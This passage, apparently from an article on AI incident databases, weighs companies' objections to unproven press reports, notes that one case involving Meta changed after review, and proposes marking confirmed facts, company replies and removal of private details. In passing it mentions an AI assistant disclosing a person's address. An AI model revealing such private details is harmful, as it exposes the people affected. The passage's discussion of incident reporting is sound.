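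Companies can fairly object that press reports may be wrong and that an unproven accusation can stay in a database for years. Robb's story, for example, changed in important ways after he went through the records with Meta. The databases could mark which facts the company or an outside investigator has confirmed, and let companies add a reply. The databases should also remove private details, such as an address that an assistant disclosed, to avoid spreading them further.
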